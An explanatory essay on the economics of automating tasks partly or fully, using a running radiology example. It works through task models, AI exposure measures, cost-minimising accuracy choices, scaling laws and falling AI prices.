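# How Much of a Task to Automate: The Economics of Partial and Full Automation

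## Tasks, exposure and what a degree of automation means

Automation is the use of machines, including software, to do work that people used to do. Economists study when firms automate and how this affects output, wages and employment. Firms can often automate only part of a task. A hospital, for example, can have radiologists read every medical scan unaided, have software read them all, or divide the reading between the two. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models this division as a choice a firm makes to keep its costs down, which can lead to no, partial or full automation. Much economic research on automation, including the older model that this one departs from, assumes that each task is done either by a machine or by a person.

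### The task model

Most products and services require many tasks. A radiology department books patients, positions them in the scanner, reads the scans, types up the dictated reports and discusses results with surgeons, and it cannot make up for unread scans by booking more patients. In the task model, each task on such a list is done by labour or capital, whichever can do it more cheaply.

Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, set out the rule for many kinds of worker; with one kind it is short. If an hour of labour costs *w* and yields ψ_L(x) units of task *x*, then a unit costs w/ψ_L(x) when people do it. If a unit of capital costs 1 and yields ψ_K(x), a unit of the task costs 1/ψ_K(x) when machines do it. The cost of the task is the smaller of the two:

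p(x) = min{ w/ψ_L(x), 1/ψ_K(x) }

When no machine can yet do a task, ψ_K(x) is zero and labour keeps the task at any wage. Suppose a typist costs $30 an hour and types ten reports an hour, which comes to $3 a report. Speech-recognition software would take over the whole task at $1 a report and none of it at $4. Except at an exact tie, either people or machines do the whole task, because the model makes them perfect substitutes within it. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, defends this assumption with the example of a welding robot, which for practical purposes replaces a human welder at the narrow job of welding car parts.

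Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, trace the first model of this idea to David Champernowne in 1961. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, made it part of a theory of growth. He considered inventions that save labour but need more capital, and found that only countries with high productivity adopt them; where wages are low, producers do better to keep the workers.

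Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, argued that computers could take over "routine" tasks, those a machine can do by following explicit rules. They predicted that as computing got cheaper, firms would buy computers for routine work and want more people for the rest. US data from 1960 to 1998 fitted this prediction. From the 1970s, routine work declined and nonroutine analytic and interactive work grew, mostly in the industries that computerised fastest. Their table lists medical diagnosis as a nonroutine task that computers would help people do. They mentioned pattern-recognition software, but as a technology under development that had so far mattered little. Software of that type now reads scans, so the boundary between the two kinds of task has moved, though the logic of the model is unchanged.

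In *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), Acemoglu and Restrepo added the invention of new tasks, at which people have the advantage, as a force that counters automation. In their model, automation expands the range of tasks done by capital, while new tasks expand the range done by labour. How workers fare depends on the balance between the two, and on whether the savings from cheaper production offset the loss of the old tasks.

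Each task is either fully automated or left to people, but the firm can still choose what share of its tasks to automate. Nakamura and Zeira order the tasks by k(j), the amount of capital a machine needs to do task *j*. A machine is worth using if R·k(j) ≤ w, where *w* is the wage and *R* is one plus the interest rate (they assume machines wear out in a single period). The firm therefore automates every task below some cut-off and leaves the rest to people. If the radiology department has twenty tasks and software is worth using for seven of them, its share of automated tasks is 35%. If wages rise or software gets cheaper, the cut-off moves up to an eighth task, and with enough small tasks the share can take almost any value between 0 and 1.

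Whether a task is all-or-nothing thus depends a good deal on how finely one divides the work. O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, lists 18,796 tasks, and Li and colleagues count 73,308 smaller activities within them, nearly four per task. An economist can always split a half-automated task into one that is automated and one that is not. Acemoglu and colleagues do something like this when they treat programming and maintaining a machine as separate tasks that people still do. Restrepo concedes in a footnote that one could instead treat automation as partial, with capital and workers producing a single task together, as when women and children tended the spinning machines that replaced skilled artisans.

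Splitting a task into parts works well when the parts can be done separately, but less well for reading a scan. If software spots 90% of tumours, the radiologist does not know in advance which ones it will miss, so the job cannot be divided into nine parts for the software and one for the radiologist.

### Exposure, and why it is not a forecast

Deciding how far to automate requires some idea of what is technically possible. Economists use the term exposure for the share of tasks, or of working time, that a technology could technically affect. The most commonly used measure comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023). *GPTs are GPTs* rated tasks by whether a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) could cut the time they take by at least half with no loss of quality. It estimated that around 80% of US workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about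 19% could see at least half affected.

Their ratings fall into four classes. E0 means no meaningful exposure, and E1 means the AI system alone could halve the time a task takes. E2 tasks would need additional software around the model, and E3 tasks would need the model to handle images. Reading scans fits best in E2 or E3. By convention, an E1 task scores 1, an E2 or E3 task scores one half, and an E0 task scores zero. An occupation's exposure is the weighted average of its tasks' scores.

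Giving E2 and E3 tasks half credit is a convention, and it greatly affects how many workers count as exposed. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, varied that credit and counted the US workers in occupations with exposure above 0.5. On the 2023 ratings, the count is 5.5 million with no credit, 36.2 million with half credit and 74.1 million with full credit. They argue that data cannot settle which credit is right, because the question is how much a speed-up should count today if it needs software nobody has built. When they re-rated the tasks using newer models, evidence about current systems and data on actual use, the exposure of general paediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05.

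The threshold of one half is at least as awkward for a question about degree. A task that AI could speed up by 30% scores zero, even though partial automation might save about that much, and a task that it could speed up by 95% scores the same as one at 50%. Mouchel and colleagues found that 304 of the 1,288 tasks with recorded use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, were tasks that their own adjusted index put in E0. Most of the 304 involve some drafting or paperwork within a job whose slow part is something else. Averaging exposure across tasks also hides differences between occupations. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) points out that two occupations with the same average exposure may fare quite differently if the exposed tasks in one of them form a chain, or if a single unexposed task holds up the others.

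Even a perfect measure of exposure would leave out cost. In Nakamura and Zeira's line of tasks, machines exist up to a technological frontier, but firms use them only where they cost no more than the wage. They assume that wages are always high enough for firms to use machines all the way to the frontier. Without that assumption, software might exist for twelve of the department's twenty tasks but save money on only seven. Suppose a scan-reading program costs a hospital $100,000 a year and saves 1,000 hours of radiologists' time. At $150 an hour, it saves $150,000 and is worth buying. In a country where the same hour costs $30, it saves only $30,000 and is not worth buying, though it is just as capable there. The *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) includes cost in its definition of exposure, classing a task as exposed in a given country only if the technology is good enough and cheap enough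 that typical employers there would cut the human labour on it.

### What a degree can measure

"Thirty per cent automated" can mean several things. The table shows four of them for the radiology department. The numbers are again invented. A reading takes four minutes for the easier half of the scans and twelve for the harder half, an average of eight.

| What the degree counts | In the department | Degree | Reading time saved |
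|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks in the firm | Software does 7 of 20 tasks, and reading scans is not among them | 35% | None |
| Share of steps in a task | Software does 2 of the 5 steps in a reading: it fetches earlier images and measures what the radiologist has found | 40% | 12.5% |
| Share of cases handled without a person | Software clears 30 of every 100 scans, all of them easy | 30% | 15% |
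| Share of work time saved on each case | Software marks suspicious areas in advance, and a reading takes 6 minutes in place of 8 | 25% | 25% |

The savings differ more than the degrees of automation do. Fetching and measuring are two of the five steps but take only one of the eight minutes. The scans that software can clear by itself are the quick ones, so they make up 30% of the cases but only 15% of the work. Because only the slower scans then reach the radiologists, their average time per scan rises from 8 minutes to 9.7, which can mislead a manager.

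Unlike the other units, time has a price, so a hospital can compare hours saved directly with the cost of the software. It would first have to convert steps or cases into hours. Li and colleagues therefore use the share of human work time that AI displaces. Here, automation intensity, or degree of automation, means the share of a task's work, from 0 to 1, that a machine does in place of people, counting only the part of the task that a machine could do. If phoning the surgeon takes a fifth of the time on each case and no software can do it, the radiologist still makes the phone calls at an intensity of 1.

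Technology that saves time on each case is hard to classify in the task model. Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish automation, which moves a task from people to machines, from technology that makes workers more productive at tasks they keep, as a better drill does. Software that marks suspicious areas while a radiologist still reads every scan seems closer to the second kind. Measured by hours, though, it is partial automation, because the hospital needs a quarter less reading time for the same number of scans. Both descriptions are defensible, but they lead to different predictions about wages, so it helps to check which one an author is using.

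### The engineers' scales

Engineers were grading automation by degree decades before economists took an interest in doing so. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) considers how an operator's control of remote underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms varies with the "degree of automation", which it grades on a ten-level scale. At the lowest level, the person decides and acts without help. At successively higher levels, the computer offers options, recommends one, acts if the person approves, or acts unless the person objects in time. At the highest level, the computer decides and acts alone.

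Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the single scale of automation into four, for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A scan-reading system might rank high on analysis and at the bottom on choosing an action if it analyses every image and leaves every decision to the radiologist.

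These scales measure authority, meaning who decides and who can overrule whom, not labour. Software that proposes a diagnosis and waits for approval stands at the same level whether the approval takes ten seconds or ten minutes, although the hospital's labour costs would be very different. The levels are also only ranks, so level six does not mean that the machine does 60% of the work. The engineers saw early that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", in the words of Parasuraman and colleagues. The simple task model leaves this out. A radiologist who checks a machine's findings is doing a different job from one who reads scans unaided, and the checking itself takes time.

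### Margins, interiors and corners

Economists find the best degree of automation by comparing the benefit and cost of a small increase. The marginal benefit is the labour cost that the increase saves, and the marginal cost is what the increase costs to supply. A firm should keep automating as long as the marginal benefit exceeds the marginal cost.

Suppose each tenth of the hospital's reading time is worth $40,000 a year in wages. Software that saves the first tenth costs $10,000 a year. The second tenth costs a further $15,000, the third $25,000, the fourth $35,000 and the fifth $60,000, and the cost of each additional tenth keeps rising after that. The hospital should stop at four tenths, where it saves $160,000 for $85,000 and is $75,000 better off. Automating the fifth tenth as well would leave it $20,000 worse off than stopping at four. A best choice strictly between 0 and 1 is called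 an interior solution. If every tenth cost less than $40,000, the best choice would be full automation, and if even the first cost more, it would be no automation. Both are called corner solutions.

The hospital may also face a fixed cost if it automates at all, perhaps for connecting the software to the image archive. This cost does not change the best stopping point, but it can make any automation a mistake. At $90,000 a year, it would exceed the $75,000 gain, and the hospital should keep reading its scans by hand.

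The same arithmetic explains why, in the task model, a task is automated either fully or not at all. In that model, machines and workers each have a constant cost per unit of work. If automating each tenth of a task cost a hospital $30,000 and saved it $40,000, the hospital would gain from automating all ten. Partial automation of a single task can be the best choice only if further steps cost more than earlier ones or save less. Li and colleagues focus mostly on cost, since a moderately accurate AI system can be cheap, while the last few points of accuracy, which full automation often needs, can cost many times as much.

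## The firm's cost problem and its three outcomes

In the hospital example, each further tenth of reading time cost more to automate than the one before. The simplest formula with this property is quadratic. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses it for a firm that decides what fraction of its positions to automate with AI. The paper is mainly about the customers that firms lose when laid-off workers spend less, but the cost side of its model makes sense without that part.

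### A quadratic example

Suppose a person in a given position costs *w* a year and a machine doing the same work costs *c*, so that automating the position saves s = w − c. The firm must also fit the machine into the rest of its work, and it starts with the positions where this is easiest. If it automates a share *a* of its positions, its average cost per position is

C(a) = w − s·a + (k/2)·a²

The last term is the integration friction, and *k* measures how fast it grows. The squared term can be read as a sum over positions lined up from easiest to hardest, with an integration cost that rises linearly from zero for the first to *k* for the last. The position at point *a* costs k·a to integrate, and integrating all the positions up to that point costs (k/2)·a². This is much like Nakamura and Zeira's line of tasks, along which a firm automates up to a cut-off.

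Automating slightly more saves *s* and costs k·a. The firm should stop where the two are equal:

a* = s/k, or 1 if s/k is greater than 1

Suppose a worker costs 100, a machine costs 30 and *k* is 100, all in thousands of dollars a year. The saving *s* is then 70 and the best rate is 0.7.

| Share automated | Wages and machines | Integration | Total per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
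| 0.5 | 65 | 12.5 | 77.5 |
| 0.7 | 51 | 24.5 | 75.5 |
| 0.9 | 37 | 40.5 | 77.5 |
| 1 | 30 | 50 | 80 |

At the best automation rate, the firm saves $24,500 per position. Full automation saves $20,000 per position, so a manager who compared it only with no automation would automate everything and save $4,500 less per position than at the best rate. The difference comes from the hardest 30% of positions, which each cost between $70,000 and $100,000 to integrate but save only $70,000.

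The gain at the best rate is *s*²/(2*k*), so it shrinks quickly as labour gets cheaper. If the worker cost 50 and nothing else changed, *s* would fall to 20, the best rate to 0.2 and the gain to $2,000 per position.

Suppose the firm must also pay a fixed cost of $490,000 a year if it automates at all. Automating 70% saves $24,500 per position before that cost, so it is profitable only above 20 positions. Full automation saves $20,000 per position and needs at least 25. A firm with 22 positions would therefore profit from 70% automation but lose money from full automation.

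If *k* is 70 or less, the best rate reaches 1 and the firm automates everything. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that with no friction, the model reduces to the all-or-nothing choice of the task model. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) also reaches an all-or-nothing result, but for a different reason. It models an expert whose output is the product of many tasks, so each task a better machine takes over makes the next more valuable to automate. The expert does best to automate either all the tasks a machine can do or none.

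Without a fixed cost, the quadratic firm always automates something as long as machines are cheaper than people, because the first position costs nothing to integrate. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, avoids this by adding a cost proportional to *a*, so that even the first step costs something. He says he set his cost parameters so that firms in his pessimistic scenario would end up near a degree of one half. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas likewise use illustrative values. A quadratic model can show how partial automation becomes the cheapest choice, but it cannot show how often this happens, because that depends on *k*, which neither paper measures.

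### Choosing an accuracy

In the quadratic example, a degree of 0.7 means that seven in ten positions disappear and the other three are unchanged. Li and colleagues instead model automation within a single task. Their firm chooses the accuracy of its AI system, which determines how much of the work people still have to do. They also replace the assumed friction with a cost curve fitted to experiments on image-recognition models.

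A firm has to make *Y* decisions in a period, such as whether each scan shows a tumour. Each decision takes a person τ hours at a wage of *w*, so doing the task by hand costs wτY. A share δ of that time goes on work that AI could in principle take over. A system of accuracy *q* saves a proportion r(q) of this automatable time, and costs κ(q, Y) to build and run. With AI, the whole task costs

C(q) = [δ(1 − r(q)) + (1 − δ)]·wτY + κ(q, Y)

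The proportion *r* is both the labour substitution ratio and the automation intensity. The first term inside the brackets is automatable work that people still do, and the second is work that no available AI could do.

Suppose the hospital spends $500,000 a year on its radiologists' time, 80% of it for reading scans and 20% for phoning surgeons. As before, it pays $85,000 a year for software that saves 40% of the reading time. The radiologists still do 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 68% of the original work, which costs $340,000. Adding the software brings the total to $425,000, a saving of $75,000 a year.

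It helps to rewrite the problem in terms of what the firm gains. Let *B* stand for the wages paid for automatable work, δwτY, which is $400,000 at the hospital. The gain from adopting a system is

r(q)·B − κ(q, Y)

The phone calls cost the same whatever the hospital buys, so they affect the decision only by leaving less reading time to save.

Li and colleagues split the firm's problem into two decisions, whether to adopt AI and how accurate the system should be. They first find the accuracy that would give the largest gain if the firm adopted. They then compare the total cost at that accuracy with the cost of doing everything by hand, and the firm adopts only if AI is cheaper.

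This order matters because the firm needs engineers to design and maintain the system however accurate it is. Greater accuracy then requires more training data, longer training or a larger model, and a larger model costs more each time the firm uses it. Li and colleagues estimate that the engineering alone costs about $3.49 million over five years, with $2.14 million to build the system and $295,000 a year to maintain it, discounting future costs at 5%. They base this on a single IBM forecasting project and update it for wage growth, so the estimate may be far off for other firms. At that price, a system would have to save roughly $770,000 of labour a year to cover the engineering costs. Our hospital spends only $400,000 a year on reading scans, so it could not justify building even a perfect system with free training data. It would have to buy one from a developer with many customers.

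### The conditions for each outcome

Let K(r) be the lowest cost of a system accurate enough to save a share *r* of the automatable work, and let K′(r) be the marginal cost of increasing that share.

| Outcome | Condition at the margin | Condition on the totals |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation | B is at least K′(r) at every r up to 1 | B is greater than K(1) |
| Partial automation | B equals K′(r*) at some r* between 0 and 1, and K′ is rising there | r*·B is greater than K(r*) |
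| No automation | None needed | r·B is no greater than K(r) at any r |

The marginal benefit is *B*, because each extra hundredth of the work that AI takes over saves a hundredth of the wages. Li and colleagues state their conditions in terms of a measure of the AI's error, but the result is the same because the hours saved in their model rise in proportion to the fall in that measure. The benefit stays constant until the AI reaches the required accuracy, normally that of competent workers, and then drops to zero because no labour remains to save. If the rising marginal cost exceeds the benefit before that point, people do the rest of the work.

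The paper's appendix also describes no automation as the case where marginal cost exceeds marginal benefit at the required accuracy. This also holds for partial automation, so only comparing total cost and total benefit can distinguish the two. A fixed cost affects only the totals, so it cannot turn full automation into partial automation.

Li and colleagues call full automation feasible if it costs no more than doing the work by hand, and optimal if no other choice is cheaper. In the quadratic example, full automation is infeasible for the firm with 22 positions. For a firm with 30, it is feasible and gains $110,000 after the fixed cost, but automating 70% gains $245,000. A study based only on whether AI could replace people at a profit would wrongly count the larger firm as fully automated and the smaller one as not automated at all.

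### What the model holds fixed

Li and colleagues take wages, the prices of computing and data, the amount of output and the set of tasks as given. This is reasonable for one hospital, which can buy software without affecting what radiologists earn, but less so for a whole economy. If every hospital cut its reading time, radiologists' pay might fall, which would reduce the saving from automating further. But cheaper readings might also lead doctors to order more scans, and the larger output, *Y*, would help cover the cost of the system. The model also leaves out new tasks that AI creates, such as auditing the software.

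A further assumption is that AI and people are perfect substitutes within the automatable part of the task. A person can finish whatever the AI leaves unresolved, with no loss in the handover and no gain from having two opinions.

Perhaps the most debatable assumption is that the firm gains nothing from accuracy above the human level. The authors admit that better systems could improve quality or raise output. They defend leaving this out by arguing that accuracy gets so much more expensive as it rises that a system as good as a person should become worth building before a better one does.

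This is plausible where a firm mainly wants to save wages, but reading scans is not obviously such a case. A missed tumour can harm the patient and cost the hospital far more than an hour of a radiologist's time. A hospital that counted this cost might keep paying for more accuracy after it had automated all the labour, and might also adopt a system that wage savings alone would not justify. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax a similar assumption in an extension of their model. When a machine produces more than the worker it replaces, each firm expects to win customers from its rivals, so it automates more than it would for the cost savings alone. Leaving out such gains probably makes automation look less attractive than it is.

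Li and colleagues describe partial automation as often the cheapest choice in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. But their equations take prices as fixed and describe the best choice at those prices. If the required accuracy stays the same while the cost of reaching it falls, K′(r) falls at every *r* and the stopping point moves towards 1. They also note that general-purpose models are already good enough for some tasks without further training. For those tasks, the firm never reaches the steep part of the cost curve and only has to compare the cost of the software with the wages. More tasks should fall into this group as general models improve. So I find their case for partial automation persuasive at any given date, but weaker as a forecast.

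### Paying for accuracy once or on every case

Whether a larger firm should automate further than a small one depends on what the costs of automation rise with.

Suppose, as another illustration, that a firm buys accuracy once and can then use it on any amount of work. A system that takes over a share *r* of the work costs A/(1 − r), so halving what is left for people doubles the price. If *B* is now the wage bill over the system's lifetime, the firm pays

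(1 − r)·B + A/(1 − r)

This is lowest when the two terms are equal, which leaves people with a share of

1 − r = √(A/B)

Let *A* be $10,000. With a wage bill of $1 million, people keep 10% of the work, and the firm spends $100,000 on wages and $100,000 on the system. With a wage bill of $100 million, people keep 1%, and the firm spends $1 million on each. The larger firm automates more of its work because each percentage point automated saves a hundred times as much in wages, while both firms pay the same price for a given level of accuracy. The larger firm still spends ten times as much on wages as the smaller one.

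A firm with a wage bill below $40,000 should not adopt AI. At exactly $40,000, the best system does half the work and costs $20,000, as much as it saves in wages. A firm that adopts AI in this example therefore automates at least half the work, even though the cost curve is smooth. The formula also rules out full automation, since the price becomes infinite as *r* approaches 1. Li and colleagues allow for full automation because people make mistakes too. An AI system that only has to match them has a finite price, and a large enough wage bill can justify it.

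Industrial economists worked out the same logic for the quality of ordinary products. In *Product Quality and Market Size*, Berry and Waldfogel (2010) compared newspapers and restaurants across American cities. A newspaper improves mainly by hiring more or better reporters, whose salaries do not depend on how many copies it sells. A restaurant improves largely by spending more on every meal. They found that larger markets have better newspapers on average, with little increase in variety, but a wider range of restaurants. In the theory, which they credit to Avner Shaked and John Sutton, market size multiplies the profit from quality but not its fixed cost, just as *B* multiplies the saving from accuracy but not its price. Newspapers also compete for readers, which a hospital choosing software for its own use does not, so the findings support the logic but are not direct evidence about automation.

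In the quadratic example, by contrast, a firm with *L* positions pays *L* times the average cost, including friction. Since *L* multiplies every term, it cancels out, and the best rate is 0.7 whether the firm has 30 positions or 30,000. The firm's size affects only whether it can cover the fixed cost.

Scale affects the best degree of automation when the cost of automating does not grow with scale, regardless of when the firm pays or whether the cost is quadratic. Connecting a machine at a branch office may be a one-time job, but a firm with twice as many branches pays for it twice as often, so for this purpose the cost behaves like a recurring one. Bayraktar's quadratic cost, by contrast, does not grow with the workforce. If his economy had twice as many workers and twice as much capital, the benefit of automation would double at given wages while its cost stayed the same, so the best degree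 of automation would rise.

Other models of AI also include costs that recur with each unit of work. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), firms compare the cost of an hour of human work with the cost of the computing power an AI needs plus the time a person spends reviewing and correcting the result. If an hour costs $40 and review takes a quarter of an hour, AI is worth using on any task where the computing costs less than $30. Tasks differ in how much computing they need, so a firm automates some and not others. A firm with ten times as many customers would automate the same tasks, unless it also had to make a fixed investment in integration, which its future savings would have to cover.

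*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a similar calculation to AI agents, systems that carry out actions on a user's behalf. It asks what share *a* of an agent's actions should go ahead without human review. Reviewing an action costs c_r, and skipping the review causes an expected harm of *h*, which grows with *a* because unreviewed errors feed into later actions. If β measures how strongly errors spread, the best share is

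a* = (c_r − h)/(2βh)

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. With β at 1.5, an agent should take 78% of its actions unreviewed if the harm is 30% of the cost of review, but only 8% if it is 80%. If errors do not spread, β is zero and the answer is again all or nothing. The number of actions does not appear in the formula, so a company whose agent takes a million actions a day should review the same share as one whose agent takes a hundred.

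Real AI systems have both kinds of cost, and even a small recurring cost can change the result for large firms. If the system in the earlier example, where accuracy costs A/(1 − r), also has running costs of 0.25% of the wage bill, likewise divided by (1 − r), the share left to people becomes √(A/B + 0.0025). For the firm with a wage bill of $1 million, this share rises only from 10% to about 11%. For the firm with a wage bill of $100 million, it rises from 1% to about 5%, and further growth would not bring it below 5%.

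In image recognition, Li and colleagues find that running costs are small compared with other costs, so accuracy there is close to a one-time expense. This is why the number of users who share a system has such a large effect on their results. Large language models may be different, because a developer can often get better answers by letting the model do more computing on each question. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* notes that developers can spread the cost of training over all later use, while spending on each answer can only grow so far before the AI costs too much to be useful. It adds that a model may use more computing either because it is doing a larger task, which would also have taken a person longer, or because it needs more for the same task. Only the second makes AI more expensive relative to the labour it saves.

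Epoch AI and the philosopher Toby Ord disagree about how long this burden will last. Ord argues that recent training methods improve models mostly by letting them make use of longer answers, which users must pay for every time. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, Epoch AI agrees with much of this but replies that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast, and that Ord's estimates rest on limited data. If Epoch AI is right, recurring costs will hold back automation less each year, for small firms as well as large ones. In the quadratic example, cutting the machine's cost from $30,000 to $10,000 raises the best rate from 0.7 to 0.9 for every firm large enough to cover the fixed cost.

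## What each gain in accuracy costs

When a firm builds its own AI system, how steeply the cost rises with accuracy depends on how fast the model improves as the firm spends more on training. This improvement is regular enough for researchers to fit formulas to it, called scaling laws. In a typical scaling law, error falls smoothly as resources grow, but each further reduction takes more resources than the last.

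### A formula for error

Li and colleagues measure a model's error by its cross-entropy loss. An image classifier gives a probability to each possible answer, and its loss on one image is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the right answer. If *p* is 90%, the loss is 0.11. At 50% it is 0.69, and at 1% it is 4.6. The model's overall loss, *H*, is the average over many images. They fit it with

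H = e^k · (α/D^a + β/T^b + σ/M^c + G)

Here *D* is the number of training images, *T* is the number of training steps, and *M* is the model's size in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). The other letters are constants estimated from an experiment, and most depend on how many answers the model chooses between.

Each fraction shrinks as its resource grows, but more and more slowly. For a choice between two answers, *b* is 0.40, so halving the training term takes 5.7 times as many steps, and halving it again takes 32 times the original number. Because the terms are added together, a developer gains little from increasing one resource when most of the error comes from the others.

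The experiment used the Swin Transformer, an image-recognition model. Li and colleagues first trained it on 500 of the 1,000 kinds of object in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further) to tell apart 2, 10, 100 or 500 of the remaining kinds. They tried five amounts of data, from 13 to 1,300 images of each kind, and four model sizes, from 7,300 to 87.8 million parameters. This gave 80 settings with 50 observations each, or 4,000 in all. They fitted the formula to 80% of the observations and tested it on the rest, where it explained 96.3% of the variation.

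That is a close fit, but the test observations came from the same experiment, so they show only that the formula works within its range. Li and colleagues do not claim more. The formula is least reliable near perfect accuracy, where a firm chooses between partial and full automation. In most scaling laws, the constant *G* is the error that no amount of resources can remove. Here the estimate is −0.30, with a standard error of 0.17, which would mean that unlimited resources push the loss below zero, an impossible result.

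### Diminishing returns

Li and colleagues use the formula to compare a small and a medium configuration. They treat the labour saved as proportional to the fall in loss.

| | Small | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 25,000 | 100,000 |
| Training steps | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Parameters | 250,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Labour saved, 2 possible answers | 80.4% | 91.1% |
| Labour saved, 500 possible answers | 35.1% | 75.1% |

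The computation needed for training rises with model size times training steps, a product 100 times as large in the medium configuration as in the small one. The medium configuration saves only another 11% of the work on the two-answer task, but another 40% on the 500-answer task, because the small model left so much of that work undone. For the 500-answer task, 1% more of all three resources raises the labour saved by 0.85% in the small configuration and by 0.16% in the medium one.

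In the earlier example where accuracy cost A/(1 − r), halving the share of work left to people doubled the price. In these configurations, halving it takes roughly 30 to 60 times as much training computation, though Li and colleagues did not choose them to reach each level of accuracy with the least computation.

The 500-answer figures are more trustworthy because the two-answer part of the experiment used at most 2,600 images, and even the small configuration lies far outside that range. Both sets of ratios also appear to treat the work as finished only when the loss reaches zero. Competent workers make some mistakes, so a model that only has to match them would save a larger share.

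### The bill for building a system

Li and colleagues divide the cost into engineering, data, training and running the model. Engineering costs the same at any accuracy, an estimated $3.49 million over five years, and this expense ruled out a purpose-built system for a single hospital. The estimate is based on an IBM project that did not involve recognising images.

The cost of data rises with accuracy. People have to label the training images, and Li and colleagues value the labelers' time at the wage of the workers who normally do the task. They assume that eight people judge each image and that the developer collects a fresh set six times a year. At their default prices, each image in the set costs $6.19 over five years. The 25,000 images of the small configuration would cost about $155,000, and the 100,000 of the medium one about $619,000.

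The dollar cost of training is harder to estimate. Li and colleagues assume 1,000 trial rounds while the developer settles on a design, then six retrainings a year. But their published price for training computation does not follow from the chip prices and speeds they list, and a chip speed labelled as per hour looks like a speed per second. The discrepancy could matter a great deal because training computation grows a hundredfold between the two configurations. If training is cheaper than they assumed, the cost curve in dollars is flatter, and full automation would be economical for more tasks than they found.

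Li and colleagues estimate that running costs are small, even though they assume that workers make one decision per second, which gives the AI a very large number of images to process.

Li and colleagues assume that the developer builds a separate model for each decision in a task, so a task with several decisions is more expensive to automate. Data, training and running costs multiply, and each model also has to be more accurate. Suppose a radiologist looks for ten conditions in a scan and gets something wrong in 5% of scans. If errors are independent, software that matches this record can misjudge each condition only about 0.5% of the time.

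### Models that arrive already trained

In 2026, many firms can rent a general-purpose model and pay for each use instead of training their own. The developer has already paid for the training, so the firm's options are more like a price list that shows the cheapest model for each level of accuracy. The model in the experiment had at most 88 million parameters and was trained on 500 kinds of object, so it represents these systems poorly.

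Prices on this list are falling quickly. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) explains that the estimate tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score at each date. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, according to *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less. That is a fall of roughly 80-fold a year, which is unusually fast.

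Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the decline at 5- to 10-fold a year, and Epoch AI gave a similar range in February 2026. An older Epoch AI study, with data to early 2025, found declines of 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. It compared prices per token (a word or part of a word), which can overstate the decline when newer models write much longer answers.

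Even the slowest of these rates is far above the one Li and colleagues assume. In their cost estimates, the price of computing falls by a little under a fifth each year, and they do not account for better training methods. In the earlier example, a firm with a wage bill of $1 million left 10% of the work to people. If the price of accuracy fell 13-fold while wages stayed the same, the firm would leave them 2.8%.

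However, these estimates cover only the cost of computation. The salaries of engineers and of the people who label images have not fallen in the same way. *The Price of Progress* also finds that running the best available models has become more expensive. A firm that needs accuracy only the newest models can reach has to pay that price or wait for cheaper models to catch up.

### Buying accuracy at the time of use

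Firms can also pay for a model to work longer on each case. OpenAI published results showing that its o1 model's score on AIME, an American school mathematics contest, rose from around 20% to around 80% when it used about 100 times as much computation per problem. Epoch AI discusses these results in its reply to Ord. The score rose roughly with the logarithm of computation, so each tenfold increase added about 30 percentage points. If a problem cost 1 cent at 20%, it would cost 10 cents at 50% and $1 at 80%, so the first 30-point gain would add 9 cents per problem and the second would add 90 cents.

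So the curve bends upwards here too. The alternative to longer answers is more training, but in the same results, 100 times as much reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. Ord infers that matching the gain from longer answers would take 10,000 times as much training. Epoch AI treats that figure with caution because OpenAI's chart has few points and no numbers on its horizontal axis, and it expects that training methods have improved since.

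### Half the time or four times in five

Exam questions are short, but much paid work takes hours. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. Length here means the time a human expert would need, not the time the agent takes. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it is expected to succeed four times in five. Most of the test tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

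Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons from METR's data file.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

The 80% horizon is four to ten times shorter than the headline figure, so a firm that needs 80% reliability can hand over only much shorter tasks.

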